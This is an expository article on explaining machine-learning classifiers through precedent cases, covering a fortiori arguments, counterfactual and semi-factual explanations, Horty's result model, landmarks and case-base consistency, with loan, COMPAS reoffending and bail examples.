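# Explaining model decisions with precedent cases: a fortiori arguments and counterfactuals

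## What it means to explain a prediction by past cases

Explanation by precedent explains a machine-learning model's output by pointing to earlier cases whose outcomes are known. When a bank's model turns down a loan application and the applicant asks why, the bank can show her a previous applicant with a higher income and smaller debts who was also turned down, or one very like her who got a loan, without describing the model's arithmetic. The approach comes partly from computer models of how lawyers argue from precedent, and partly from case-based reasoning, a branch of computing in which a program tackles a new problem by looking up old ones and reusing their solutions. Researchers have tried it on credit, drink-driving tests, hospital discharges and predictions of reoffending.

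### Training data as case law

The model being explained is usually a binary classifier, a program that takes a description of something and assigns it one of two outcomes, such as approve or refuse. The description is a list of feature values, such as an income and a sum of existing debt. A learning algorithm, rather than a person, sets the rule that links features to outcomes. Developers give the algorithm a table of training data, in which each row holds the feature values of one past instance and its known outcome (the label), and the algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs mostly agree with the labels. Each row can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per feature. The trained model divides that space into two regions, and the surface between them is the decision boundary. A person can read the rule from a small decision tree, but in a large neural network it is spread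 over so many numbers that no one can follow it, which is why people call such models black boxes.

A row of training data resembles a decided lawsuit summarized by its relevant facts. The feature values correspond to the facts and the label to the judgment. Van Woerkom's doctoral thesis, *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (2025), starts from this similarity and compares a learning system's use of training data with a court's use of earlier judgments. In this vocabulary, a case is a set of feature values together with an outcome, and the case base is the collection of past cases. The focus case is the new one whose predicted outcome needs explaining, and a precedent is a past case cited to explain it.

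The comparison also assumes that each feature, like each relevant fact in a lawsuit, helps one side or the other. For example, higher income favours approval and more debt favours refusal. This assumption, called feature direction, does not always hold. Prakken and Ratsma (2022), in *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, give the example of blood pressure, where low and high readings both point to disease and only the middle range points away from it.

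Courts also have rules for which decision prevails. A court with the authority to do so can overrule an earlier decision, and a superior court's judgment outranks an inferior one's. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) treats legal reasoners as binary classifiers and has to add a ranking by court and date to settle conflicts between precedents. A table of training data has no such rules for choosing between two rows with opposite labels. Its labels are also not always decisions. The developers of COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used to assess the risk of reoffending, trained it on records of whether people reoffended. Such a record is evidence about what tends to happen, but it has no authority over anyone, so it is a precedent only in a loose sense. Van Woerkom also considers filling the case base with the model's own past decisions. The precedents are then real decisions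 by the same decision-maker, and they show how consistent it has been.

### One refusal, explained four ways

Suppose a bank's model refuses an applicant who earns £30,000, owes £8,000 and wants to borrow £20,000. The case base contains four past applicants.

| | Income | Existing debt | Amount requested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus case | £30,000 | £8,000 | £20,000 | Refusal (predicted) |
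| Case A | £29,000 | £8,000 | £20,000 | Refusal |
| Case B | £36,000 | £6,000 | £18,000 | Refusal |
| Case C | £30,000 | £8,000 | £10,000 | Refusal |
| Case D | £38,000 | £8,000 | £20,000 | Approval |

Case A is the closest match, which the literature calls a similar or factual example. It is a fair answer if the applicant is asking whether the bank treats people like her this way. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) write in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, a survey of explanations that use real training examples, that similar examples give people confidence in a prediction, though only in the close neighbourhood of the case being explained. But the applicant earns £1,000 more than A did, so she can accept that A deserved a refusal and still think that she does not.

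The applicant in case B earned more than she does, owed less, asked for less, and was still refused. If that application was too weak, hers is too. This is an a fortiori argument (Latin for "from the stronger"), in which a case with weaker grounds for an outcome already received it, so the present case should as well. In the language of precedent, B forces the refusal. The argument addresses the question "why should I accept this, given how others fared?" *Knowledge Lite Explanation Oriented Retrieval* (Bridge and Cummins, 2005) gives the example of a friend in a bar who wants to persuade you that you are too drunk to drive. Her best example is someone of your sex and weight who had eaten as little as you, had drunk less, and was still over the limit. To persuade you that you are fit to drive, she would look for the reverse, perhaps a lighter person who had drunk more and was under the limit.

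Case B is more convincing than case A because it is much less similar to the applicant. A program that always retrieves the nearest case will miss B.

Case C supports a different kind of explanation, called a semi-factual: "Even if you had asked for only £10,000, the bank would still have refused you." It describes a changed version of the applicant's request with the same outcome, so she learns that the size of the loan is not the obstacle. Aryal and Keane (2026), in *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (explainable AI), give a nearly identical example, in which an applicant refused $70,000 would still have been refused $10,000, and they concede that it can seem unhelpful. Semi-factuals are more helpful when the decision is favourable. In their other example, a man with a middling credit score is approved for a $20,000 loan and learns that he could have had $65,000.

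C is also an a fortiori precedent, since a smaller request should have made refusal less likely. A fortiori arguments and semi-factuals overlap when a change that should have helped did not. An a fortiori argument cites a real past case and compares it with the focus case on every feature, whereas a semi-factual is a claim about the focus case, usually about one feature. A program can support that claim by running an invented case through the model.

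Case D is the only approval. D matches the applicant on debt and amount but earned £8,000 more, which suggests the statement "if you had earned £38,000, the bank would have approved the loan". This is a counterfactual explanation. It tells her what would have had to be different, which is probably what most refused applicants want to know. D is her nearest unlike neighbour, the most similar past case with the other outcome. It shows that this combination of values has been approved before, and the bank can check whether the model would approve it now by running the altered application through the model. Case B was refused with an income of £36,000, less debt and a smaller request, so if the bank's decisions respect the feature directions, the applicant needed to earn more than £36,000 but no more than £38,000.

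Poché and colleagues define counterfactuals and semi-factuals by their distance from the focus case *x*, where *h*(*x*) is the model's prediction on *x*. The counterfactual is the training case *x*′ closest to *x* for which *h*(*x*′) ≠ *h*(*x*), and the semi-factual is the training case *x*′ farthest from *x* for which *h*(*x*′) = *h*(*x*). Taken literally, "farthest" would often pick out an applicant who differs on everything, which would teach people little. Aryal and Keane define the semi-factual more practically, as a case that ideally differs from the focus case on one key feature and stays close to it on the rest.

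### Explaining the model and justifying its output

A bank can produce all four explanations without examining the model's internals. Such explanations are post hoc, meaning that a separate method generates them after the prediction. Prakken and Ratsma's method needs only the training data, the feature directions and a way to see the model's output for a given input, so it can be used even when the model's internals are a trade secret or unreadable.

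However, case B may have played no part in the model's refusal. Prakken and Ratsma say that their method cannot show how the model reached a decision, only under which assumptions one could justify that decision by argument from precedent. Trying to justify a decision this way can still be useful, particularly when the attempt fails. Learned classifiers seldom get everything right, so if the precedents do not support the model's output, the output may well be wrong, and the applicant has something specific to contest.

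The gap nearly disappears for *k*-nearest-neighbour classifiers, such as the one Bridge and Cummins use. Such a classifier finds the *k* past cases most similar to the new one and lets them vote on the outcome, with closer cases counting for more. An applicant who is shown one of these cases sees part of the computation. But the more persuasive case, B in the example, need not be among them. A counterfactual falls in between, because it makes a testable claim about how the model's output depends on its input but doesn't describe the mechanism.

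### Two lines of research and where they joined

The legal line of work begins with HYPO, a program that Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley described in 1987. It dealt with American trade secrets law, where a trade secret is hard to define strictly. HYPO therefore described disputes by factors, which are typical patterns of fact that strengthen or weaken the plaintiff's claim without deciding it. It also handled factors that come in degrees, called dimensions. HYPO used these to build three-step arguments in which one side cites a precedent, the other points out a relevant difference or cites a precedent of its own, and the first side replies. CATO, which Vincent Aleven and Ashley developed in the 1990s to teach law students, kept this pattern. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (Bench-Capon, 2021) lists CATO's factors, thirteen for each side. For instance, it counts for the plaintiff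 if the defendant bribed an employee, and for the defendant if outsiders could reverse-engineer the product.

Both programs could argue either side of a dispute, which makes them useful for practising arguments but does not settle when a court has no choice. In *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent* (2011), the philosopher John Horty set out to find the logic by which earlier decisions bind later courts and still leave them some freedom. One of his answers is the a fortiori principle, which says that a precedent binds when the new facts support its outcome at least as strongly as the old facts did. Horty first published it in 2004, and Bram Roth reached it at about the same time. Van Woerkom gives the example of a judge who has granted bail to someone with strong local ties, no apparent risk of reoffending and no record of turning up for trial. The judge must then also grant bail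 to an otherwise identical defendant who does have such a record. In 2019 Horty extended the theory to dimensions, which made it usable for incomes and debts. Legal scholars have criticised the theory as too simple an account of common-law precedent. This criticism matters less for explaining classifiers, which requires a sound model of a fortiori reasoning but not a full model of courts.

Computing researchers reached the same idea from a practical problem. Case-based reasoning programs had long justified their answers by showing the nearest neighbour. In *Explanation oriented retrieval* (2004), Doyle, Cunningham and colleagues observed that this might be the wrong case to show, and that cases between the focus case and the decision boundary are more persuasive. They scored past cases by "explanation utility" instead of similarity. According to Bridge and Cummins, an expert preferred the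 case nearer the boundary in eight of nine comparisons, and in the ninth the nearest neighbour was identical to the focus case. The test was small and had only one judge, but its result fits the logic of cases A and B. Aryal and Keane (2023) sifted 1,150 search results for their survey *"Even if" Explanations* and found no earlier AI paper that proposed this type of explanation.

In Doyle's setting, a case-based program both made the prediction and explained it. Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, left the prediction to a black box and used cases only to explain it. The usual way to explain a black box was to train a readable set of rules to imitate it, but the imitation loses some accuracy. They cite a 1998 study by Pedro Domingos in which the readable copy kept only 60 per cent of the accuracy gained by combining many models. They instead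 show the user cases from the black box's own training data. Their system makes small changes to the focus case, one feature at a time, and records the black box's prediction for each altered version. It then fits a simple linear model to those results, giving the most weight to the versions closest to the focus case, to find how much each feature matters in that region. Finally, it uses these importances as weights to find the focus case's nearest neighbour in the real training data.

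Nugent and Cunningham's main argument for explaining predictions with past cases was that users who distrust a black box will more readily believe a real event than an abstract rule. They also acknowledged that a newcomer to the field may not see why the retrieved case is relevant, because much of the expertise is hidden in the similarity measure.

Counterfactual explanation came out of a legal dispute over whether the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) argued that it creates no binding right and proposed a kind of explanation companies could offer anyway. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her loan because her income was £30,000, and that it would have offered her one at £45,000. They wanted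 explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or change their situation to get a better one next time. They argued that explanations can do this without conveying the algorithm's internal logic, because a counterfactual describes how the decision depended on external facts. The ideal counterfactual changes those facts as little as possible, an idea they took from the philosophical concept of the "closest possible world".

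That definition does not require a past case. Most programs that followed altered the focus case more or less at random until the prediction changed, and some of the results were absurd, such as advice to earn a million dollars or to change sex. In *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, Keane and Smyth (2020) returned to using past cases because a real case is at least possible. In one of their examples, an 80 kg man who drank six units in an hour on an empty stomach is over the limit, while an otherwise identical man who drank them in an hour and a half is under it. They also found that such closely matched pairs are rare in real data.

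Researchers applied the legal work to machine learning at about the same time. From 2016 Kristijonas Čyras and colleagues had been explaining outcomes through chains of argument over past cases, but only with yes-or-no features that didn't favour either outcome. In 2020 Prakken presented the first version of his model, under the same title as the later paper in which he and Ratsma extended it. The model combined Horty's theory with HYPO-style argument and used a classifier's training data as the precedents. HYPO's successors worked from the facts of a dispute towards an outcome, whereas in Prakken's model the classifier has already supplied the outcome and the precedents have to support it.

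The Dutch police have since used Horty's dimensional theory in a system that helps staff identify fraudulent web shops. In *An Exploration into A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation as an Interpretable Classification Approach*, Peters, Bex and Prakken made predictions directly from precedents, without a black-box model. On some tasks this did about as well as a decision tree, although it may need a fallback method to do so.

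## When a precedent settles a new case

In the loan example, case B forced the refusal of a weaker application. Horty's result model turns this comparison into a definition that a program can check. The definition uses only each precedent's facts and outcome, so it suits training data, where labels come without reasons.

### The strength order

Every feature needs an order on its possible values. The notation *v* ⪯ *w* means that the value *w* favours outcome 1 at least as strongly as *v* does. Suppose an offender is judged to be at high risk (outcome 1) or low risk (outcome 0) of reoffending. More prior offences favour "high risk", so 3 ⪯ 7. A lower age also favours "high risk", so ages are ordered from oldest to youngest, and 40 ⪯ 20. Both orders are reversed for the outcome "low risk".

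The values can be categories instead of numbers. HYPO ranked a company's security measures by how much they helped the plaintiff, from minimal measures, through controlled access to the premises and limits on visitors, up to limits on employees' entry. Some pairs of values may have no ranking. For example, a judge might think any schooling makes a defendant less likely to flee, without ranking a degree above or below a school diploma.

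Now let *G* be the facts of a precedent, *F* the facts of the focus case and *s* an outcome. *F* is at least as strong as *G* for *s* if it is at least as strong on every feature *d*:

*G* ⪯ₛ *F* if and only if *G*(*d*) ⪯ₛ *F*(*d*) for every feature *d*.

A case base forces outcome *s* for *F* if it contains a precedent with facts *G* and outcome *s* such that *G* ⪯ₛ *F*, where ⪯ₛ is the strength order. One such precedent is enough, however dissimilar it looks to *F* and however many other precedents there are, because the result model uses no weights or voting.

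Because the features have no weights, a small shortfall on one feature stops a precedent from settling the focus case, even if the focus case is far stronger on all the others. A feature is a relevant difference if the focus case is not at least as strong on it for the outcome as the precedent. This includes features on which the two cases have values that can't be ranked. Prakken proved in *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint* that a case base forces an outcome exactly when some precedent with that outcome has no relevant differences from the focus case. A program can therefore go through the precedents one by one, list the relevant differences of each, and stop at the first empty list.

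Ignoring a court's reasons can also leave open a case that those reasons would settle. Prakken discusses a tax dispute over whether someone who moved abroad had changed fiscal domicile. In the precedent, the court found a change of domicile for a taxpayer who spent 30 months abroad and earned 60 per cent of his income there. A new taxpayer has spent only 24 months abroad but earned 75 per cent of his income there. Under the result model, the shorter stay is a relevant difference, so the precedent does not settle the new case. Horty's other theory, the reason model, can also take account of what the first court ruled. If that court had ruled that 12 months abroad were enough at 60 per cent, Prakken's version of the reason model would force a change of domicile for the new taxpayer as well. A row of training data would record the 30-month stay but not the ruling that 12 months were enough.

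### Five offenders and a sixth

The following example adapts one that van Woerkom and three colleagues published in 2024. The case base holds five past offenders, and the focus case is a 35-year-old with four prior offences, written (35, 4).

| Past case (age, priors) | Outcome | Relevant difference from (35, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| (30, 1) | Low risk | Priors: the focus case has more |
| (45, 4) | Low risk | Age: the focus case is younger |
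| (30, 2) | High risk | Age: the focus case is older |
| (35, 7) | High risk | Priors: the focus case has fewer |
| (40, 3) | High risk | None |

Only the precedent (40, 3) forces an outcome. That offender was older than the one in the focus case and had fewer prior offences, but still counted as high risk, so the focus case must count as high risk too. The other two high-risk precedents each point to high risk at least as strongly as the focus case on one feature, and can't settle it. Neither low-risk precedent forces a low-risk outcome.

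Each precedent settles a region of cases. The case (40, 3) forces "high risk" for everyone aged 40 or under with at least three prior offences, while (45, 4) forces "low risk" for everyone aged 45 or over with at most four. On a chart of age against prior offences, each region is a rectangle that extends outwards from a corner at the precedent.

### Consistency and completeness

A case base is consistent if it never forces both outcomes for the same facts. The five cases are consistent because no high-risk rectangle overlaps a low-risk one. Adding a 35-year-old with five prior offences and a recorded outcome of low risk would make the case base inconsistent. This person is younger than the precedent (40, 3) and has more prior offences, so (40, 3) forces "high risk" for the new case, and the new case forces "low risk" for (40, 3). Inconsistent cases always come in such pairs with opposite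 outcomes, so a program only has to check the cases with one of the two outcomes.

The new case, (35, 5), also affects the focus case, (35, 4). (40, 3) still forces "high risk" for the focus case, because adding cases never cancels a forced outcome. But (35, 5) now forces "low risk" for it, since someone of the same age with more prior offences counted as low risk. An explainer could therefore support either prediction for (35, 4) with a precedent that has no relevant differences. This means an a fortiori argument from an inconsistent case base can appear flawless without proving anything. In law, dates and court rankings settle such conflicts, but training data usually lack them. The conflicts can also be very common. Van Woerkom and his colleagues found that 92 per cent of cases in the COMPAS reoffending records were inconsistent.

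A case base is complete if it forces at least one outcome for every possible set of facts. The five cases are not complete. They force neither outcome for a 45-year-old with seven prior offences, who is older than every high-risk precedent and has more prior offences than every low-risk one. No finite case base can be complete if age and the number of prior offences have no upper limit, because there could always be someone older than every high-risk precedent with more prior offences than every low-risk one.

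If a case base were both consistent and complete, it would force exactly one outcome for every set of facts, so it would itself be a binary classifier. Otherwise, for some predictions, the explainer will have either no precedent that forces an outcome or precedents that force both outcomes.

### Why landmarks are enough

The case (35, 7) does no work in the example. Anyone for whom it forces "high risk" is at most 35 and has at least seven prior offences, and (40, 3) already forces the same outcome for all of these people. A landmark is a case whose outcome no other case in the case base forces. The other four of the original five are landmarks, and together they amount to four rules:

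- High risk if aged 30 or under with at least two prior offences.
- High risk if aged 40 or under with at least three.
- Low risk if aged 30 or over with at most one.
- Low risk if aged 45 or over with at most four.

Deleting every case that is not a landmark never loses a forced outcome. Suppose that some precedent *G* forces an outcome for *F*. If *G* is a landmark, it is not deleted and still forces that outcome. If it is not, another case *G*′ with the same outcome forces the outcome of *G*. Then *F* is at least as strong as *G*, and *G* is at least as strong as *G*′, so *F* is at least as strong as *G*′ and *G*′ forces the outcome for *F* too. If *G*′ is not a landmark, the same step applies to it. Each step leads to a strictly weaker case, so no case repeats, and because the case base is finite, the search must stop at a landmark that forces the outcome for *F*.

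The proof assumes that the case base contains no duplicates. Two identical rows force each other's outcome, so neither would count as a landmark, and deleting both could lose a forced outcome. Keeping only the landmarks can make a case base much smaller. In a data set of 8,124 mushroom descriptions, van Woerkom and his colleagues found 23 landmarks.

Landmarks are also suspect, because they are the weakest cases that received a given outcome, and a wrong label can easily create one. The added low-risk case (35, 5) is a landmark, even though (40, 3) forces the opposite outcome for it. Adding it means that (45, 4) is no longer a landmark, because (35, 5) forces "low risk" for an older person with fewer prior offences. If the label on (35, 5) is a clerical error, a mislabelled case now decides every low-risk case that (45, 4) used to decide, and many more.

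### From the precedents to the model

Anyone who accepts the feature directions and the outcome in (40, 3) has to accept "high risk" for (35, 4), or else treat a stronger case less severely than a weaker one. The argument so far is about the precedents, so it holds whether or not a machine-learning model is involved.

The argument also holds of the model under two conditions. The model must give the precedent its recorded outcome, and it must respect the feature directions, which means that making a case stronger for an outcome never moves the prediction away from that outcome. Write *h*(*F*) for the model's prediction, 1 or 0. The second condition then says that *h*(*G*) ≤ *h*(*F*) whenever *G* ⪯ *F*, and the proof for a high-risk precedent takes one line:

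If *G* ⪯ *F* and *h*(*G*) = 1, then 1 = *h*(*G*) ≤ *h*(*F*) ≤ 1, so *h*(*F*) = 1.

For a low-risk precedent, the inequalities are reversed. The explainer already has the model's prediction for the focus case. The proof shows that, given the model's prediction for the precedent, any other prediction for the focus case would violate a feature direction.

The condition on the precedent is easy to test by running the precedent through the model. Classifiers get some of their own training data wrong, and if this one rates (40, 3) as low risk, that precedent is no evidence of how it treats (35, 4). For the same reason, throwing away the cases that are not landmarks can be a mistake. For a focus case of (35, 8), both (40, 3) and (35, 7) force "high risk". If the model gets (40, 3) wrong and (35, 7) right, only the redundant precedent, (35, 7), supports an argument about the model. An explainer can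 avoid the problem by replacing the recorded labels with the model's predictions before looking for landmarks.

Establishing that a model respects the feature directions is harder, but some types of model do so by construction. Van Woerkom proves this in his thesis for generalized linear models, a family that includes logistic regression. Such a model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and passes the total through a function that only rises or only falls. If the feature directions match the signs of the weights, a case that is at least as strong on every feature gets at least as high a total, and the outputs are ordered accordingly. In a logistic regression that he fitted to COMPAS data, each year of age subtracts 0.03 from the total and each recent offence adds 0.11. With these weights, (35, 4) scores 0.26 more than (40, 3), other things being equal. (45, 7)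 also scores higher than (40, 3), by 0.29, because four more offences outweigh five more years. The precedents don't settle that second comparison, since they don't specify how many years offset one offence.

It follows that the predictions of a generalized linear model always form a consistent case base, provided the feature directions are right. Van Woerkom used this to test COMPAS, whose developers say that it calculates its risk scores with linear equations. The raw scores for general reoffending, violent reoffending and failure to appear in court each had a consistency of 0 per cent, meaning that every score conflicted with at least one other. He considers missing features the most likely cause. COMPAS also uses a drug-problem score, which the published data lack, so a person who looks worse on every recorded feature may have received a lower score for having less of a drug problem.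 Another possible cause is that the scores depend on age in a nonlinear way, as other researchers had argued. He doubts that he had the feature directions wrong, since most of the features describe criminal history.

Even a model that follows every feature direction will seem to violate them if the precedents' descriptions omit information it uses. When a model contradicts the outcome a precedent forces, the explainer should first check the model's prediction for that precedent. If that prediction matches the recorded outcome, either the model goes against a stated direction or the case description is incomplete.

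### Features that interact or point both ways

The strength order compares features one at a time, so it can fail when a feature's direction depends on the values of the others. Van Woerkom and his colleagues illustrate this with an example from Prakken and Sartor (1998), in which heat and rain are each a reason not to go jogging. Suppose someone stayed at home on a hot, dry day. A hot, rainy day is at least as strong for staying at home on both features, so there are no relevant differences and the precedent forces the same outcome. But the rain may make the heat bearable, and the runner may be glad to go out, in which case the forced outcome is wrong.

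Van Woerkom and his colleagues call this an independence assumption, but it is weaker than statistical independence. Age and prior offences can be correlated, and a prior offence can count twice as much against a young offender as against an old one. The argument fails only if a feature's effect reverses direction, for example if a prior offence counted in some offenders' favour. If an expert knows of a reversal, one way to fix it is to merge the features involved. For example, temperature and rain could become a single "weather" feature that ranks hot, rainy days as better for jogging than hot, dry ones.

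A feature that is bad at both extremes can force wrong outcomes even on its own. Suppose higher blood pressure always counts towards "ill", and the case base contains a patient who was ill with a dangerously low reading of 80. That precedent forces "ill" for everyone with a higher reading, including a healthy person at 120. The result model therefore excludes such a feature in its raw form. Recording the distance from the healthy range instead would make the feature usable, but a reading 30 points too low would then count exactly as much as one 30 points too high. An order doesn't have to rank every pair of values, which allows a more careful solution. Low readings can be ranked among themselves and high readings among themselves, with the healthy range below both and no ranking between low and high. The patient at 80 then forces "ill" for someone at 70 but doesn't settle the case of someone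 at 180.

A feature can also lack a direction because it affects the outcome in two opposing ways. In one of van Woerkom's examples, a judge sets bail, the sum a defendant must pay as security for appearing at trial. Older defendants are less likely to reoffend but, in this example, more likely to flee. Bail rises with both risks, so age has a clear direction for each risk but not for bail.

### Intermediate concepts

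Risk of reoffending and risk of flight are intermediate concepts, which stand between the recorded facts and the final outcome. Legal reasoning uses many such concepts, but the plain result model leaves them out. It compares all the facts at once, which makes precedents easy to avoid when cases have many features. Bench-Capon calculated that CATO's 26 factors allow 2²⁶ different descriptions of a dispute, about 67 million, so a lawyer can nearly always find a relevant difference between a new case and a precedent. Courts could instead apply precedents to one question at a time, such as whether the plaintiff took steps to keep the information secret. Each question depends on at most five things, so at most 32 precedents would settle it, and fewer than 150 would settle every question in the domain.

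Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, in *Hierarchical Precedential Constraint*, extended the result model to intermediate concepts that either apply or do not. A later version allows for degrees. Its method is to apply the a fortiori comparison at each level in turn. Precedents first limit the value of an intermediate concept, and those limits then serve as facts at the next level, where other precedents take over. Van Woerkom's thesis works through this bail decision:

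| | Age | Priors | Reoffending risk (1–10) | Flight risk | Past trials attended | Bail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent X | 30 | 1 | 5 | – | – | – |
| Precedent Y | 20 | 4 | 8 | – | – | – |
| Precedent V | – | – | 2 | No | 80% | $2,500 |
| Precedent W | – | – | 9 | Yes | 30% | $20,000 |
| New defendant | 25 | 2 | ? | No | 50% | ? |

The new defendant is younger than X and has more prior offences, so her reoffending risk must be at least 5. She is older than Y and has fewer prior offences, so it must be at most 8. Her reoffending risk is therefore higher than V's score of 2, and she has a worse record of attending trial and the same low flight risk, so her bail must be at least $2,500. Compared with W, she has a lower reoffending risk, no flight risk and a better attendance record, so her bail must not exceed $20,000. No single precedent in the table connects age and prior offences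 with a bail amount, but these four together do. A precedent can even support an outcome different from its own, since a case in which the judge refused bail may supply the finding of low reoffending risk that gets the next defendant released.

Bench-Capon (2023), in *The Role of Intermediate Factors in Explaining Precedential Constraint*, objects that treating intermediate concepts as binding constrains later decision-makers too tightly. He compares two American trade secrets disputes. In *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery* the plaintiff had taken security measures, outsiders could have reverse-engineered the product, and the plaintiff won. In *MBL v. Diekman* the plaintiff had also taken security measures, but competitors already knew the information, and the defendant won. If the intermediate concepts are "protected" and "available", *Mason* seems to establish that protection outweighs availability,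 which would have forced a win for the plaintiff in *MBL*. But information that competitors already have is far more available than information they might work out with time and money. Bench-Capon concludes that only the underlying facts should bind. On those facts *Mason* does not settle *MBL*, because the competitors' knowledge is a relevant difference.

The same dispute arises in an example about two children. Max folded his clothes but didn't pay attention in class, and his parents let him have ice cream. Emma made her bed but interrupted her teacher. If Max's case shows that good behaviour at home outweighs bad behaviour at school, Emma must get ice cream too. Bench-Capon thinks her parents should be free to refuse, because interrupting a teacher may be worse than not paying attention.

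Prakken and van Woerkom (2025) reply in *Defending the Hierarchical Result Models of Precedential Constraint* that the outcome depends on what the parents have already decided about Emma. If nobody has yet judged whether she tidied her room, the comparison moves down to whether she folded her clothes. She did not, so Max's case does not bind her parents. If they have already accepted that she, like Max, tidied her room, the precedent binds them.

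They mainly answer that Bench-Capon treats the intermediate concepts as matters of degree, and that the version with degrees can handle his examples. They give Max 2 for behaviour at home and 3 for behaviour at school. Emma gets 3 for behaviour at home and has no score yet for school. Max's case would require ice cream for Emma only if the precedents showed that she scores at least 3 at school. They do not, because she interrupted the teacher and Max did not. If Emma had merely been inattentive, as Max was, she would match his score at school and exceed it at home, and her parents would have to give her ice cream. *MBL* could be treated in the same way, with a higher degree of availability than *Mason*.

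This answers the charge that hierarchical models must ignore differences of strength. It also shifts the difficult judgment to whoever assigns the degrees. If Prakken and van Woerkom had ranked making a bed below folding clothes, Max's case would not bind even if Emma were inattentive. They fairly point out that the plain result model has a similar weakness, since one child may throw more toys than another, or throw them harder, and a yes-or-no feature doesn't record the difference.

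The two sides also disagree about whether intermediate concepts should bind later courts. Bench-Capon holds that they should not. Prakken and van Woerkom say they cannot judge whether he is right about existing common law, but they think a sensible legal system could let such concepts bind. Canavotto and Horty, in *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*, also defend a role for them. This legal question matters less for explaining a classifier, and the two sides are closer there. Bench-Capon considers intermediate concepts invaluable for explaining a decision, because they show why the conflicting facts matter.

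Anyone building such an explainer needs a source for the intermediate values. COMPAS produces some itself, since its risk scores feed into a recommended level of supervision, and an explainer can compare precedents on both the scores and the recommendation. If a model outputs only "approve" or "refuse", a person would have to add the intermediate judgments, and the argument would then depend on those judgments as well as on the precedents.

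## Preparing training data as precedents

Before a program can search a table of training data for precedents, someone has to turn it into a case base by choosing features, removing duplicate rows and giving each feature a direction. The program can then measure how consistent the case base is and find its landmarks. The remaining question is what to do with cases that conflict.

### From table to case base

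Van Woerkom and his colleagues started from COMPAS records that the news organization ProPublica had published in 2016. They kept six features: age, sex, the seriousness of the charge (felony or misdemeanour), days in jail, days in custody and prior offences. The outcome was whether the person was jailed for a new offence committed within two years. They converted jail stays from dates to numbers of days and added up four separate counts of earlier offences. They left out COMPAS's risk scores because they wanted to compare people's circumstances with their later behaviour. Finally, they deleted duplicates and rows with missing values, which left 5,873 cases.

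Each extra feature is another possible relevant difference between cases. With fewer features, more precedents force the outcome of other cases, but more of them also conflict. Rounding values into bands, such as ages into decades, involves the same trade-off, and dropping a feature is the extreme version, with all its values in a single band. In his thesis, van Woerkom proves that banding can never raise consistency if every row stays in the table, because two cases that conflict on exact values still conflict on rounded ones.

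Duplicates must be removed because they would hide landmarks, but deleting them also discards information about how common each outcome was. If 40 people with the same features did not reoffend and one did, the cleaned table contains one case of each outcome, and the two look equally authoritative. Merging duplicates into a single case and storing the count with it is safer.

### Where feature directions come from

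Experts can often supply a direction. Criminologists, for example, have long observed that people "age out of crime", so a lower age favours "will reoffend". Experts can also give reasons for a direction and say when two values have no ranking. But they may disagree, and asking them about every category of every feature takes time.

Prakken and Ratsma instead derived each feature's direction from the data, using the Pearson correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. If a feature correlates positively with an outcome, higher values favour that outcome. For a feature with unordered categories, they treated each category as a separate yes-or-no variable and ranked the categories by their correlation with the outcome.

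This ranking goes wrong when some categories are rare. Let *p* be the share of people in a category, *q*₁ the share of those people who reoffended, and *q* the share of everyone who did. The correlation between being in the category and reoffending is then

*r* = (*q*₁ − *q*) / √(*q*(1 − *q*)) × √(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

The first part depends on how far the category's rate differs from the overall rate, which a direction should reflect. The last part depends only on the category's size and pulls the correlation towards zero when the category is small.

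In the COMPAS data, 0.4 per cent of people are listed as Asian and 34 per cent as Caucasian. Their reoffending rates were 28 and 40 per cent, respectively. If the overall rate is 45 per cent, the correlations with reoffending are about −0.02 for Asian and −0.07 for Caucasian, even though the Asian rate is much further below the average. Van Woerkom and his colleagues found that ranking by correlation put Caucasian last, as the group least prone to reoffend, and Asian a little over halfway up, while ranking by the actual rates nearly swapped their positions.

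The actual rates are not a safe basis either, because 0.4 per cent of this data is at most a few dozen people. Even with a better statistic, it would be unacceptable to tell a defendant that his race counts against him. Van Woerkom and his colleagues left race out of their final features. But if the model being explained uses race, leaving it out of the case base hides this from the people who most need to know.

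They chose logistic regression for their own analysis, which estimates all the feature weights together, and took each feature's direction from the sign of its weight. This suits a fortiori arguments better, because each weight measures a feature's effect while the others stay fixed. Suppose older applicants get more loans only because they earn more. Age then correlates with approval, but a regression that includes income can give age a weight near zero.

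When two features carry nearly the same information, regression may give their coefficients opposite signs more or less by accident. Like correlation, it also ranks every pair of values, even pairs an expert would decline to rank.

All three sources describe the world or the training data, but the explainer must explain a model. Van Woerkom and his colleagues suggest that it might be better to take the directions from the model. One way would be to fit the regression to the model's predictions instead of the recorded outcomes. If the result contradicts an expert, the builder shouldn't quietly adopt it. A credit model that treats a higher income as a reason for refusal needs repair, and an explanation that took this direction for granted would hide the fault.

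### Consistency and its price

Van Woerkom and his colleagues compared the two statistical methods on several data sets. Consistency here is the percentage of cases for which no other case forces the opposite outcome.

| Data | Cases | Consistency (correlation) | Consistency (regression) | Landmarks (correlation) | Landmarks (regression) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churn | 7,010 | 59.2% | 95.6% | 1,259 | 6,009 |
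| Admission | 500 | 80.2% | 91.2% | 41 | 90 |
| Mushroom | 8,124 | 98.8% | 100% | 23 | 23 |
| COMPAS, six features | 5,873 | 8.1% | Same | 88 | Same |
| COMPAS, age and priors | 1,342 | 4.2% | Same | 12 | Same |
| COMPAS, relabelled | 907 | 100% | Same | 6 | Same |
| Dutch tort law | 1,024 | 98.6% | Same | 18 | Same |
| Welfare | 99,988 | 71.1% | 48.5% | 634 | 462 |
| Welfare, four features | 32,876 | 67.3% | 66% | 10 | 5 |

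Churn records whether customers of a fictional phone company cancelled their contracts, Admission records whether applicants got into a master's programme, and Mushroom records whether a mushroom is edible. All three are at least partly artificial. The tort cases cover every combination of ten yes-or-no facts relevant to whether someone must pay for damage under Dutch law.

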